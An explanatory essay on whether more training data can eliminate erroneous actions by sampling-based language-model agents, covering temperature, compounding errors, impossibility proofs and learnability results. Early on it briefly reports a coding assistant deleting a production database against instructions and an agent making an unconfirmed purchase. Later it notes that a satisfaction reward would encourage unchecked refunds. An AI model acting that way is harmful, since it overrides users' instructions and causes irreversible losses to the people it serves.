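# Whether More Training Data Can Remove the Risk of Erroneous Actions by Probabilistic Models

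## How a probabilistic model acts and what counts as an error

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build AI agents by running such a model in a loop. A program gives the model a task, reads the output as an instruction to search a database, edit a file or pay a bill, carries out the instruction, and feeds the result back in. Most agents pick each piece of output partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same agent can act correctly on one run and wrongly on the next even though nothing visible has changed.

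Researchers disagree about whether training can remove the risk of erroneous actions. Some hold that the risk comes with random choice and that no amount of data removes it. Others hold that training can make it negligible, and a third group wants checks outside the model to catch errors however well the model is trained. The errors at issue are accidents, not deliberate misconduct by a model or attacks by outsiders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could act on websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such reports don't show whether the agent would do the same on every run or had drawn an unlikely action once, and the remedy depends on which it was.

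### From a request to an action

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses a customer-support agent as its running example. Suppose a customer writes that order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to look up an order, pass the case to a human, and issue a refund. Company policy requires checking the order before issuing a refund.

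The program first assembles everything the model will see (instructions, policy, conversation, list of tools) into one sequence of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The model then computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

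$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The exponential turns every finite score into a positive number, and the division makes the results add up to one. Softmax therefore gives every token some probability, however small.

Suppose a model is about to output the name of a tool, and three names have practically all the probability. (In practice a name spans several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs, but treating each name as one token doesn't affect this example.) With scores of 4.575, 0.693 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 97, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 97%, 2% and 1%. Halving the temperature doubles each score before the exponential is taken, which squares the results to 9,409, 4 and 1. A temperature of 2 gives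 the square roots of 97, 2 and 1.

| Next action | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 100% | 99.95% | 97% | 80.3% |
| Pass the case to a human | 0% | 0.04% | 2% | 11.5% |
| Refund at once | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 8.2% |

The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and takes the most likely token. At any higher setting, the program samples by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and choosing the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below 0.97 selects the lookup, one from 0.97 up to 0.99 selects the human, and anything above that sends the money. The numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so an engineer who fixes its starting point and keeps everything else the same can replay a run exactly. Some programs also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling keeps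 the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and with a total of 95%, only the lookup would remain.

A low temperature solves the problem only where the most likely action is the right one. If the model gave the immediate refund a 97% probability, temperature zero would produce the wrong action every time. Some users also can't choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers who use the company's leading models to leave out temperature and the two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, offer users no temperature setting. Even at temperature zero, runs can differ because small numerical changes on shared servers can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

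The program adds the selected token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one, until the output is complete. The program then parses the output, reading it as a structured command, such as a tool name and an order number. Software can enforce the command's format. For example, Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a strict setting under which tool calls match a prescribed format. But a refund command with the wrong amount can still match the format. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one selecting customers whose status is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending". Both queries are valid and differ by only a few tokens, but they return different sets of customers.

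Then the tool runs and returns a result, and the agent's state changes. Hydari and Iqbal write the cycle as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

where $S_r$ is the state at round $r$ (the goal, the conversation, stored material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world), $Y_r$ the model's output, $A_r$ the action parsed from it and $O_r$ the observation that comes back. If the draw fell on the lookup, the next state contains a delivery record. If it fell on the refund, the next state is one in which the money has gone. All later probabilities depend on that state, so a difference of one token can send the rest of the run down another path.

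### Where two runs can part

Sampling is one of several sources of difference. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish six layers, and the sixth covers the consequences of the other five.

| Layer | What can differ in the refund case | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw falls on another tool | The same model, text, settings and random numbers |
| Computation and serving | Other customers' requests on the same server shift the scores slightly | Control of the hardware and of how the server groups requests |
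| State and context | The program retrieves another passage of the refund policy | A frozen copy of the text that the model receives |
| Parsing and orchestration | A timeout triggers a retry or a fallback | Fixed software versions, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | The order database has changed since the last run | Recorded tool results or a snapshot |
| Business consequence | One customer gets a refund and another does not | No direct control, only tracing and measurement of whole runs |

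Execution variance means differences between runs of the same agent on the same task under the same visible conditions. A customer who sends the same message twice sees none of the factors in the middle rows, and an argument about sampling alone, whichever side it supports, covers only the first of them. Training can change the scores used in sampling, and it may make an agent less sensitive to a reworded policy or a failed tool, but it cannot keep a database from changing.

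### Variation is not the same as error

An action is erroneous if it is not acceptable for the task and situation. Under the company's policy, looking up the order and passing the case to a human are both acceptable. At temperature 1, the agent therefore departs from its usual action 3% of the time but errs only 1% of the time. That 1% is its per-step error rate, the probability that a single step of a task goes wrong.

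In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared how much models' wording and actions varied when they repeated a task. He ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model. Across the 1,140 runs, the final wording matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The sequence of tools was much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69. When the tool sequence was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in the details was not significantly related to success.

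That last result may not hold for payments, because none of Yagubyan's simulated tools moved money and his scoring accepted any details that fitted an expected pattern. The amount of a refund is one such detail, so this scoring could accept a wrong amount. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model.

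A model can also fail consistently across runs. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a 2026 paper, three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and gave mixed results on only 7. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

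An error that recurs on every run is a systematic error, or bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into the two kinds by giving one fixed model the same question, usually at least 30 times:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias reflects how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance reflects how widely individual answers scatter around the typical one. Running the agent again may avoid an error of variance but will reproduce an error of bias. However, the share of error due to variance is a poor guide to how often errors happen. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when the most common answer to a question is right, the calculation of Hägele and colleagues attributes practically all of the error on that question to variance, no matter how rare errors are. An agent that wrongly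 refunds one customer in a hundred and one that wrongly refunds one in a million would both have a variance share close to 100%.

### What more data can supply

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. An agent that has never seen the company's rule on damaged goods may be unsure whether to choose refund or lookup, and examples of the rule in use would resolve that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with that knowledge, because the situation itself does not determine the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no further training would let a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence.

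Requests to agents are often uncertain in the same way as the coin. If a customer with two broken orders writes "refund my order", the agent cannot tell from the message which one to refund, and if it has to pick, it will sometimes pick wrongly however much it has learned. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this kind of uncertainty cannot be "trained away", because it arises when the user leaves something out. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous in a similar way, such as a question about a film's release date that names no country.

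But an agent seldom has to pick, because it can ask the user. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore think the old division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty breaks down for agents, since uncertainty that is irreducible given the conversation so far can be reduced by asking another question. *LHAW* (2026), a project that deliberately removes details from long tasks, notes that an agent can recover some of them without asking the user, for example by listing the contents of a folder. It also found that current agents cannot reliably recognise when something is missing.

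Training can help a model recognize when information is missing. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that for standard customer-service forms, a model could largely learn which questions to ask from the many past dialogues available, though it might then ask for something the customer has already said. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, partly achieved this recognition without training. He prompted agents to report two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete, and had the program ask the user whenever the doubt passed a threshold. On simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a needed detail, this raised a combined score for asking when necessary and only then by 73%, averaged over five models, compared with agents that reported a single confidence figure. Missing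 information therefore sets a minimum error rate only where the agent must act without asking or looking for it.

"More data" can mean three different things. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from a large body of text to assign high probability to the token that came next. Suppose the text includes records in which one clerk in a hundred refunds without checking, and nothing in the records distinguishes that clerk's cases from the others. The best possible prediction then assigns an unchecked refund a probability of 1%. More records of the same kind would let the model estimate that probability more precisely but would not lower it.

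Fine-tuning, the later training that changes how a model behaves, can use demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. The learning rule is much the same as in earlier training, but whoever selects the examples can leave out the careless clerk's work. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The agent then meets situations that its own mistakes create, which demonstrations by competent people rarely show. However, the scoring has to catch those mistakes, and a reward for satisfied customers would instead encourage the agent to give refunds without checking them.

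Yagubyan suggests that training of these later kinds explains his results, because many examples of a task share the same sequence of tools while the names and dates vary, which makes the training signal clearer for the sequence. This is plausible, but he compared finished models and did not vary their training. In *Scaling agent reasoning with variations*, Amazon researchers draw a related lesson from agents that shop and book travel on websites. They say more data is necessary but insufficient, because typical training data does not show how an agent should revise its plan as a page changes.

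### Four meanings of "remove the risk"

People who ask whether training can remove the risk of erroneous actions may have any of four things in mind:

1. No error is possible. The probability of an erroneous action is exactly zero in every situation the agent can meet.

2. Error is as rare as one likes. For any error rate above zero that someone names, some amount of data and training gets the agent below it.

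3. Error is rare enough for the use. The rate stays under a limit that depends on what a mistake costs and on who would notice it. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks may make a useful assistant and an unacceptable autonomous system. For aircraft they cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

4. Tests have shown that error is that rare. Besides having a low rate, the agent has given its owner good evidence of it.

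Much of the dispute depends on which of these a writer means. Under plain sampling, "no error is possible" is false, because softmax gives the unchecked refund some probability whatever the training. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but the model still errs when the most likely action is wrong. These errors need not matter to a support desk with 10,000 refund requests a year if its agent errs once in a million requests, which would mean about one wrong refund in a century. It is harder for the desk to know that its agent is that reliable, because an agent that errs on 1% of requests still has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent test requests without a mistake.

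## The view that training cannot remove the risk

Those who think the risk is permanent accept that training makes errors rarer. But they claim that an agent that draws its actions from a probability distribution, and receives requests nobody prepared it for, will always have some chance of acting wrongly, however much data its developers collect. Over enough requests or long enough tasks, that chance leads to actual errors.

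The best-known holder of this view is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called language models that write one token at a time "doomed" and their errors "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the argument in New York in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduce a social media post in which he wrote that training makes errors less likely, but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely".

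Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that nobody can guarantee that what a model generates is factual. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucinations (plausible but false statements produced by a model) to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It argues that they are not random errors, because the transformer produces coherent language without any contact with the world, and that fine-tuning does not change this. Several papers also offer mathematical proofs of a limit. Not all of these writers attribute the errors to chance, and some of their arguments would apply equally to a model with no randomness.

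### A probability that never reaches zero

The simplest argument comes from the softmax formula, which gives every token a probability above zero. If a wrong action has a nonzero probability, the agent will sometimes take it.

Suppose that, after training, the customer-support agent scores looking up the order 20 points above issuing an immediate refund. At temperature 1, the refund is then $e^{-20}$ times as likely as the lookup, or about 2 in a billion. A company handling 10,000 requests a year would average one such error in almost 50,000 years. But a model provider serving many companies should expect about two wrong refunds over a billion such decisions, with an 87% chance of at least one.

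More training can widen the gap, and every additional 2.3 points cuts the probability of the error tenfold, but only an infinite gap would reduce it to zero. Training also has less effect as the error becomes rarer. When a model learns from text or demonstrations, each example lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to the probability that the token still has, so at 2 in a billion the score barely changes. Reinforcement learning can penalize only what the agent does in training, and the agent would need nearly 500 million attempts, on average, to produce this refund once.

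The wrong refund is also just one of many unlikely tokens. If 100,000 others each trail the lookup by 20 points, their combined probability is about 1 in 5,000. Most would produce gibberish that the program cannot parse as a command, which is a nuisance rather than a wrong payment, but some might produce a valid command.

One objection to this view is that a program need not sample from the whole distribution. Top-p sampling gives the tokens it leaves out a probability of exactly zero. A 95% cutoff excludes both the refund, at 2 in a billion, and the 100,000 unlikely tokens. Even without a cutoff, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to zero once the gap passes about 104 points. The permanent nonzero probability is therefore a property of plain sampling, which engineers can choose not to use.

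Like a low temperature, though, a cutoff cannot help when the wrong action is the most likely one. It can also let through less likely mistakes. If the agent gives the correct lookup a 90% probability and the mistaken refund 10%, a 95% cutoff keeps both. Training still has to make the right action the most likely by a wide margin.

### Errors that multiply with length

LeCun gets a much larger effect from small probabilities by taking length into account. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. A one-token answer is correct with probability $1-e$, a two-token answer with probability $(1-e)^2$, and an answer of $n$ tokens with probability

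$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

A harmless synonym does not count towards $e$, because the answer is still in the correct set. For an agent, $n$ can stand for the number of steps in a task and $e$ for the error rate at each step.

| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right therefore completes only 37% of its 100-step tasks without an error. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%, but the agent still completes only 37% of 1,000-step tasks without an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success falls to one half after about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and after about 700 at 0.1%. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*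 quotes a supporter of LeCun, posting as Razied, who finds this discouraging because halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of text that a model can keep coherent.

The formula alone does not show that training cannot fix the problem, because the chance of success on a task of fixed length approaches 100% as $e$ approaches zero. A 100-step task needs an error rate of about 0.01% to succeed 99% of the time, and a 1,000-step task needs about 0.001%. LeCun also needs a reason why $e$ should stop falling.

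Yann LeCun argued for this view in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). People ask many similar questions, so developers can collect good answers to perhaps 80% of them and fine-tune the model on those answers, which LeCun expects it to learn. In his view, the rest form a "long tail" too large and varied for any training set to cover, and a prompt far enough from the training data can produce nonsense. His evidence was rather weak. He mentioned prompts made of random characters, which are closer to an attack than to a customer's request, and questions with a few words replaced by their equivalents in another language. When Fridman asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break a model, LeCun gave no figure.

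Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

A constant error rate is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own long-tail argument. Suppose the developers have covered 80% of requests. The agent errs on 0.01% of steps in those requests and 1% of steps in the rest. Over 100 steps, it completes 99% of the familiar tasks and 37% of the unfamiliar ones, or 87% overall. Putting the average error rate into the formula gives 81%. The difference is modest, but over nine in ten failures come from the unfamiliar fifth of requests, so an owner would learn more from identifying those requests than from knowing the average error rate.

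LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, and by 2025 his slide, as quoted by PPC Land, included the words "assuming independence of errors". If errors are not independent, the risk of a failed run may be lower or higher. When errors come in clusters, the same number of errors spoils fewer runs. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely. According to Razied, this happens because a model learns from text written by people but continues text written partly by itself, and each token it adds takes it a little further from the text it learned from. When asked to play chess and comment on the game, ChatGPT would at some point write that a queen had been captured when it had not. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the model treated the statement as true and based further moves on it.

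For agents, the formula's most important assumption is that no error can be repaired. A support agent that types a wrong order number gets nothing back from the database and can try again, but it may not be able to recover money it sends by mistake. A 100-step task might contain 99 steps that can be retried and one payment, in which case the formula with $n = 100$ badly overstates the danger, at least for an agent that notices its mistakes. Razied doubts that models can learn to notice them, because they would need a collection of their own mistakes, with corrections, many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this difficulty, since the agent produces its own mistakes as it trains. A critic in the same discussion replies that a model that reasons in writing can notice and revise a wrong answer, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. *What does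 Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he regards such written reasoning as a trick that does not really solve the problem. Miranda proposes an experiment comparing the formula with a model in which an agent that has gone off course has some chance of returning at each step.

LeCun's proposed redesign would no longer make decisions token by token. The system would first search for a good complete answer, using a learned function that scores how well an answer fits the question, and only then put it into words. This would address the exponent $n$ but would not obviously address error, because the scoring function would also come from training. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says planning systems can go wrong because their objective does not match the real one or because their model of the world is inaccurate. If imperfect coverage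 of rare situations keeps $e$ above zero, a redesigned system would face the same long tail.

### Tasks beyond what a model can compute

The next argument, from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), does not rely on probability. The paper treats a language model as a function that always returns the same answer to the same text. It assumes only that a computer can carry out the function and that the computation always finishes. A "ground truth" function gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and developers can train the model on any number of correct examples. The paper defines hallucination as any answer that differs from the ground truth, which is much broader than the usual meaning.

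The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Version 0 of the model has seen no examples, version 1 has seen the answer to question 0, version 2 has seen the answers to questions 0 and 1, and so on. If every version answers every question, the answers form a table whose diagonal contains each version n's answer to question n. The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the ones on the diagonal.

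| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Version 1 | no | **yes** | no |
| Version 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Version 0 is wrong about question 0, version 1 about question 1, and so on. The versions learn from the same truth that the construction defines, but this is not circular, because version 2 is trained only on the answers to questions 0 and 1, and the answer to question 2 has not yet been fixed. More data doesn't help, since it only turns the model into a later version, which is wrong about a later question.

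One error per version would be a small risk, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the result. They define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all versions up to that row, which is possible when answers are free text because there are unlimited answers to choose from. Every version then gets infinitely many questions wrong. In the simple ordering above, a version that has seen a million examples is wrong about every question after those million.

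That last consequence shows how peculiar the constructed truth is. Nothing that a model learns from the examples carries over to the next question, because the correct answer is always defined to differ from the model's answer. A company's refund policy doesn't depend on what the model answers. The theorem establishes that each model fails on some task, but not that any single task makes every model fail, let alone that handling refunds is such a task. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so that hallucination is inevitable in practice as well, but this doesn't establish whether a model will fail on the requests a particular support desk receives. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in use, a point that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) builds on.

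Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not account for the errors models make on tasks within their computing power, and that larger models and more data may reduce and possibly eliminate those errors. A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but one that answers any question it has not seen will be wrong in some possible world. They also say that their main theorem does not apply when a model gets information from a source other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator. The support agent uses such a source whenever it looks up an order.

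They nevertheless conclude that nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as programmed restrictions, knowledge bases or human control. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) follows them and proposes that developers aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it. This advice may be sensible, but the theorem gives it little support because it does not identify which decisions a given model will get wrong.

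A related argument concerns what a model can compute in the time it has, rather than what it can compute in principle. Xu and colleagues' list of difficult problems includes the trivial-sounding task of writing out every string of $n$ characters in a two-letter alphabet. At $n = 30$ there are more than a billion strings. Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument in *Hallucination Stations* entirely on time. A transformer compares every token in its input with every other, so an input of $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, takes on the order of $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, whatever the question. Sikka and Sikka gave one of Meta's small Llama models two 17-token prompts, one about renewable energy and one an algebra puzzle, and it performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on each.

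The Sikkas conclude from this that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that takes more operations than it performs. According to their theorem, a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that need on the order of $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is a quantity smaller than $N$. The proof relies on a 1965 result by Hartmanis and Stearns that computers with more time can solve problems that computers with less time cannot. The Sikkas add that one agent often cannot check another's work either. Their example is a salesman's route through 20 cities. To confirm by brute force that the route is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with around $10^{17}$ others.

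The theorem is weaker than it looks for inputs of ordinary size. Whenever $d$ is at least as large as $N$, $n^3$ is smaller than $N^2 \cdot d$. With 1,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers per token, the formula gives the model 4 billion operations, while $n^3$ stays below 1 billion. The formula also leaves out most of the computation. For the 17-token prompts, $N^2 \cdot d$ is less than a million operations, over 100,000 times fewer than the Sikkas measured, because short prompts spend nearly all their computation on multiplying by the model's weights. The threshold is therefore not $n^3$, although a limit of this kind does exist for long enough inputs and hard enough tasks.

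A model also performs a new computation for every token it writes. LeCun, who considers this a fault of language models, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the computation behind an answer is proportional to the number of tokens in it. So a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers does thousands of times as much computation as one that answers in a single token. The Sikkas reject this objection, though they describe their answer as intuitive and leave a rigorous one to later work. They argue that reasoning tokens do not make the basic operation more powerful, and that the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many complex tasks. They cite an experiment by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs.

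The first reason does not answer the objection, because repeating a limited operation can achieve what performing it once cannot. The second reason holds for models that work everything out in text. With 20 disks, the Towers of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, too many to write out within any ordinary output limit. But an agent can write and run a program that prints the moves, so the model only has to get a few lines of code right. The Sikkas accept that systems that combine several models, or add other software to one, can do more than a single model. Agents are normally systems of this kind, so the Sikkas' extension of the theorem to agents holds only for agents that do all the work inside the model.

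Another difficulty is that their definition of hallucination includes correct answers that a model reaches without carrying out the task properly. Someone who wants to know how often an agent pays the wrong amount would not count those answers.

Hardly any of this applies to the refund case, which requires one lookup, one comparison with a written rule and a little arithmetic. Kambhampati made a similar criticism in Scientific American of the proof by Xu and colleagues. He thought the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why particular errors happen, and pointed out that models also hallucinate on simple requests, where limits on computation cannot be the cause.

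### Information that the agent does not have

A request can be simple and still leave out something the agent needs. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit from this. Let $X$ be what the model sees and $Y$ the output it ought to produce. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the right output is before anyone has read the request. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between the two is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the amount that the request reveals about the right output. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty that the request resolves:

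$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Suppose every customer has two orders and wants a refund on one of them, with each order equally likely to be the right one. Before reading the message, an agent has one bit of uncertainty about which order to refund. Half of the customers name the order, which leaves no uncertainty, and half write only "refund my order", which leaves the whole bit. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so $R^*$ is 0.5. This differs from the success rate, which would be 75% for an agent that had to pick an order, because it would be right every time when the customer names the order and half the time otherwise.

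The proof that no model can beat the ceiling is short. The right output may depend on the request and on some hidden context $C$, such as which order the customer had in mind. The model sees $X$ but not $C$. It turns $X$ into an internal representation $T$, and produces its output $\hat{Y}$ from $T$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, holds that no processing of a signal can add information about something the signal did not already reveal. Each stage can therefore only preserve or lose information about the right output:

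$$I(\hat{Y};Y) \le I(T;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the result, which holds for any architecture and any number of parameters. Sampling affects only the last stage, from $T$ to $\hat{Y}$, where a random draw may lose information. The ceiling is the same for a program that always takes the most likely token.

Majumdar then sorts tasks by what, if anything, is missing. The right-hand column applies the types to the support desk.

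| Type of task | Ceiling | Majumdar's examples | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | 1 | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification | Working out the refund on a known order under a written policy |
| Ideally verifiable | Below 1, but 1 once someone supplies the missing context | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis | Refunding an order that the customer has not named |
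| Unverifiable | Below 1 whatever anyone supplies | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Writing the apology that this customer will like best |

For fully verifiable tasks the ceiling is 1, so the theorem does not imply that an agent must ever get them wrong. For ideally verifiable tasks, the agent can raise the ceiling by asking the customer or searching a database, because the answer then becomes part of $X$. A permanent gap remains only where the right output depends on taste or judgement with no settled answer, and in those cases it is often doubtful whether a different output would be an error.

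The ceiling depends on which outputs count as the same. Many different programs can meet even a complete specification, so the specification does not determine the program's exact text, and the ceiling for that text is below 1. Majumdar notes that the ceiling for code equals 1 only if all programs that pass the same tests count as equivalent. An agent's acceptable actions should likewise count as equivalent, since switching between them is not an error.

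To support the claim that tasks have different ceilings, Majumdar compares the best scores on published benchmarks with how closely the leading models' scores bunch together. On mathematics benchmarks with exact checking, the top scores are nearly perfect where the leading models' scores have bunched. On most of the writing benchmarks, scores have bunched well below the maximum. Results on question-answering benchmarks are mixed, and scores on more ambiguous ones, such as Natural Questions, have levelled off lower. The pattern fits the theory, but the low writing scores may also reflect strict grading.

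The uncertainty $H(Y \mid X)$ in Majumdar's account is the irreducible error of pretraining, the part of a model's prediction loss that no amount of data or model size removes. In the records where one clerk in a hundred refunds without checking, it is about 0.08 bits per decision, even for a perfectly trained predictor. But this is uncertainty about what clerks do, not about what an agent should do. An agent that sampled from the perfect predictor at temperature 1 would make an unchecked refund 1% of the time, while one that always took the most likely action would never make one. So the rate of erroneous actions can reach zero even when the prediction loss cannot.

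The proof also assumes that the request is the model's only source of information about the hidden context. That is reasonable for a customer's unspoken wish, but not for a fact the model learned in training, such as the standard terms of a warranty. Such facts have to count as information available to the model, and more training data then raises the ceiling itself.

A ceiling of 1 does not guarantee good performance. Majumdar points out that a task can be fully determined by its input and still be too hard to compute. Mutual information also does not measure whether actions are correct. An agent that always refunded the wrong one of the two orders would score 1, because the right order could be inferred from its mistake. The ceiling does show where the unavoidable part of the risk lies. When the customer has named the order, the database shows that it arrived broken and the policy covers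 the case, no relevant information is missing, and any remaining error comes from the agent's training, its computation or the way the program picks its tokens.

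## The view that training can make the risk negligible

People who believe training can make the risk negligible accept that a model which gives every text some probability will sometimes produce a wrong one. Kalai and Vempala (2024) treat this as obvious in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They point out that errors will be rare if their probability is small, so the important thing is to work out the rate. Supporters of training argue that errors have causes, such as a fact missing from the training data or a reward for guessing, and that developers can train against those causes until errors are as rare as anyone likes, though still possible.

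### A learner that only memorises

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues prove a very general version of the claim. They were replying to Xu and colleagues' diagonal argument that every model gets infinitely many questions wrong, and they used a similar setup. The model always returns the same output for the same input, and they assume nothing about which outputs are right.

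For each input $s$, let $F_0(s)$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Inputs arrive at random according to a distribution $\mu$, which for a support desk would reflect how often customers send each message. The hallucination probability of a model $h$ is the chance that an arriving input $S$ gets an unacceptable output:

$$HP_\mu(h) = \Pr\left[h(S) \notin F_0(S)\right]$$

For an agent, this is the rate of erroneous actions. Each mistake counts in proportion to how often customers send the message that triggers it, so a mistake on a message that one customer in ten sends adds ten percentage points to the rate.

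Suppose a developer wants an error rate below some $\epsilon$ and will tolerate a small chance of missing it because of an unlucky training sample. According to the theorem, a single training method achieves this for every distribution and every set of right answers, given enough examples. A developer who knows roughly how long the inputs get can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Without that knowledge, the error rate still falls below $\epsilon$ eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take.

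The method in the proof is almost comically simple. A program that Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer stores every training example in a table. If an input is in the table, the program returns the stored output, and otherwise it returns an empty string. Since the stored outputs are all correct, it can only go wrong on inputs it has never seen, and the proof shows that these become rare:

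1. Choose a length $n$ such that longer inputs make up at most half of the permitted error rate, and write them off.
2. Only a finite number $k$ of inputs have $n$ characters or fewer. Write off the least common of these too, up to the other half of the permitted rate. Each input that remains has a probability of at least $\epsilon/2k$.
3. The chance that $m$ random examples all miss a given one of the remaining inputs is at most $(1-\epsilon/2k)^m$. Added up over all of them, the chance of missing any is at most $k\,e^{-m\epsilon/2k}$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows.

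By this calculation, if a desk's customers only ever sent 1,000 different messages, it would take about 2.3 million examples to get the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

None of this contradicts the diagonal argument, which Suzuki and colleagues strengthen. Xu and colleagues constructed a task to defeat each training procedure, whereas Suzuki and colleagues constructed a single task on which every possible computer program errs infinitely often. But infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose half of all requests are of type 1, a quarter of type 2, an eighth of type 3, and so on without end. A model that is wrong about every type after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many types but errs on only about one request in a million.

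### What the guarantee costs

The theorem assumes that every output in the training data is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say their argument essentially holds if the most frequent output for each input is acceptable. In that case, records in which one clerk in a hundred gives refunds without checking would do no harm, provided the learner stores what most clerks did.

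The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives later. If an agent was trained on last year's requests and customers have since started asking for different things, the guarantee does not apply to its performance on this year's requests.

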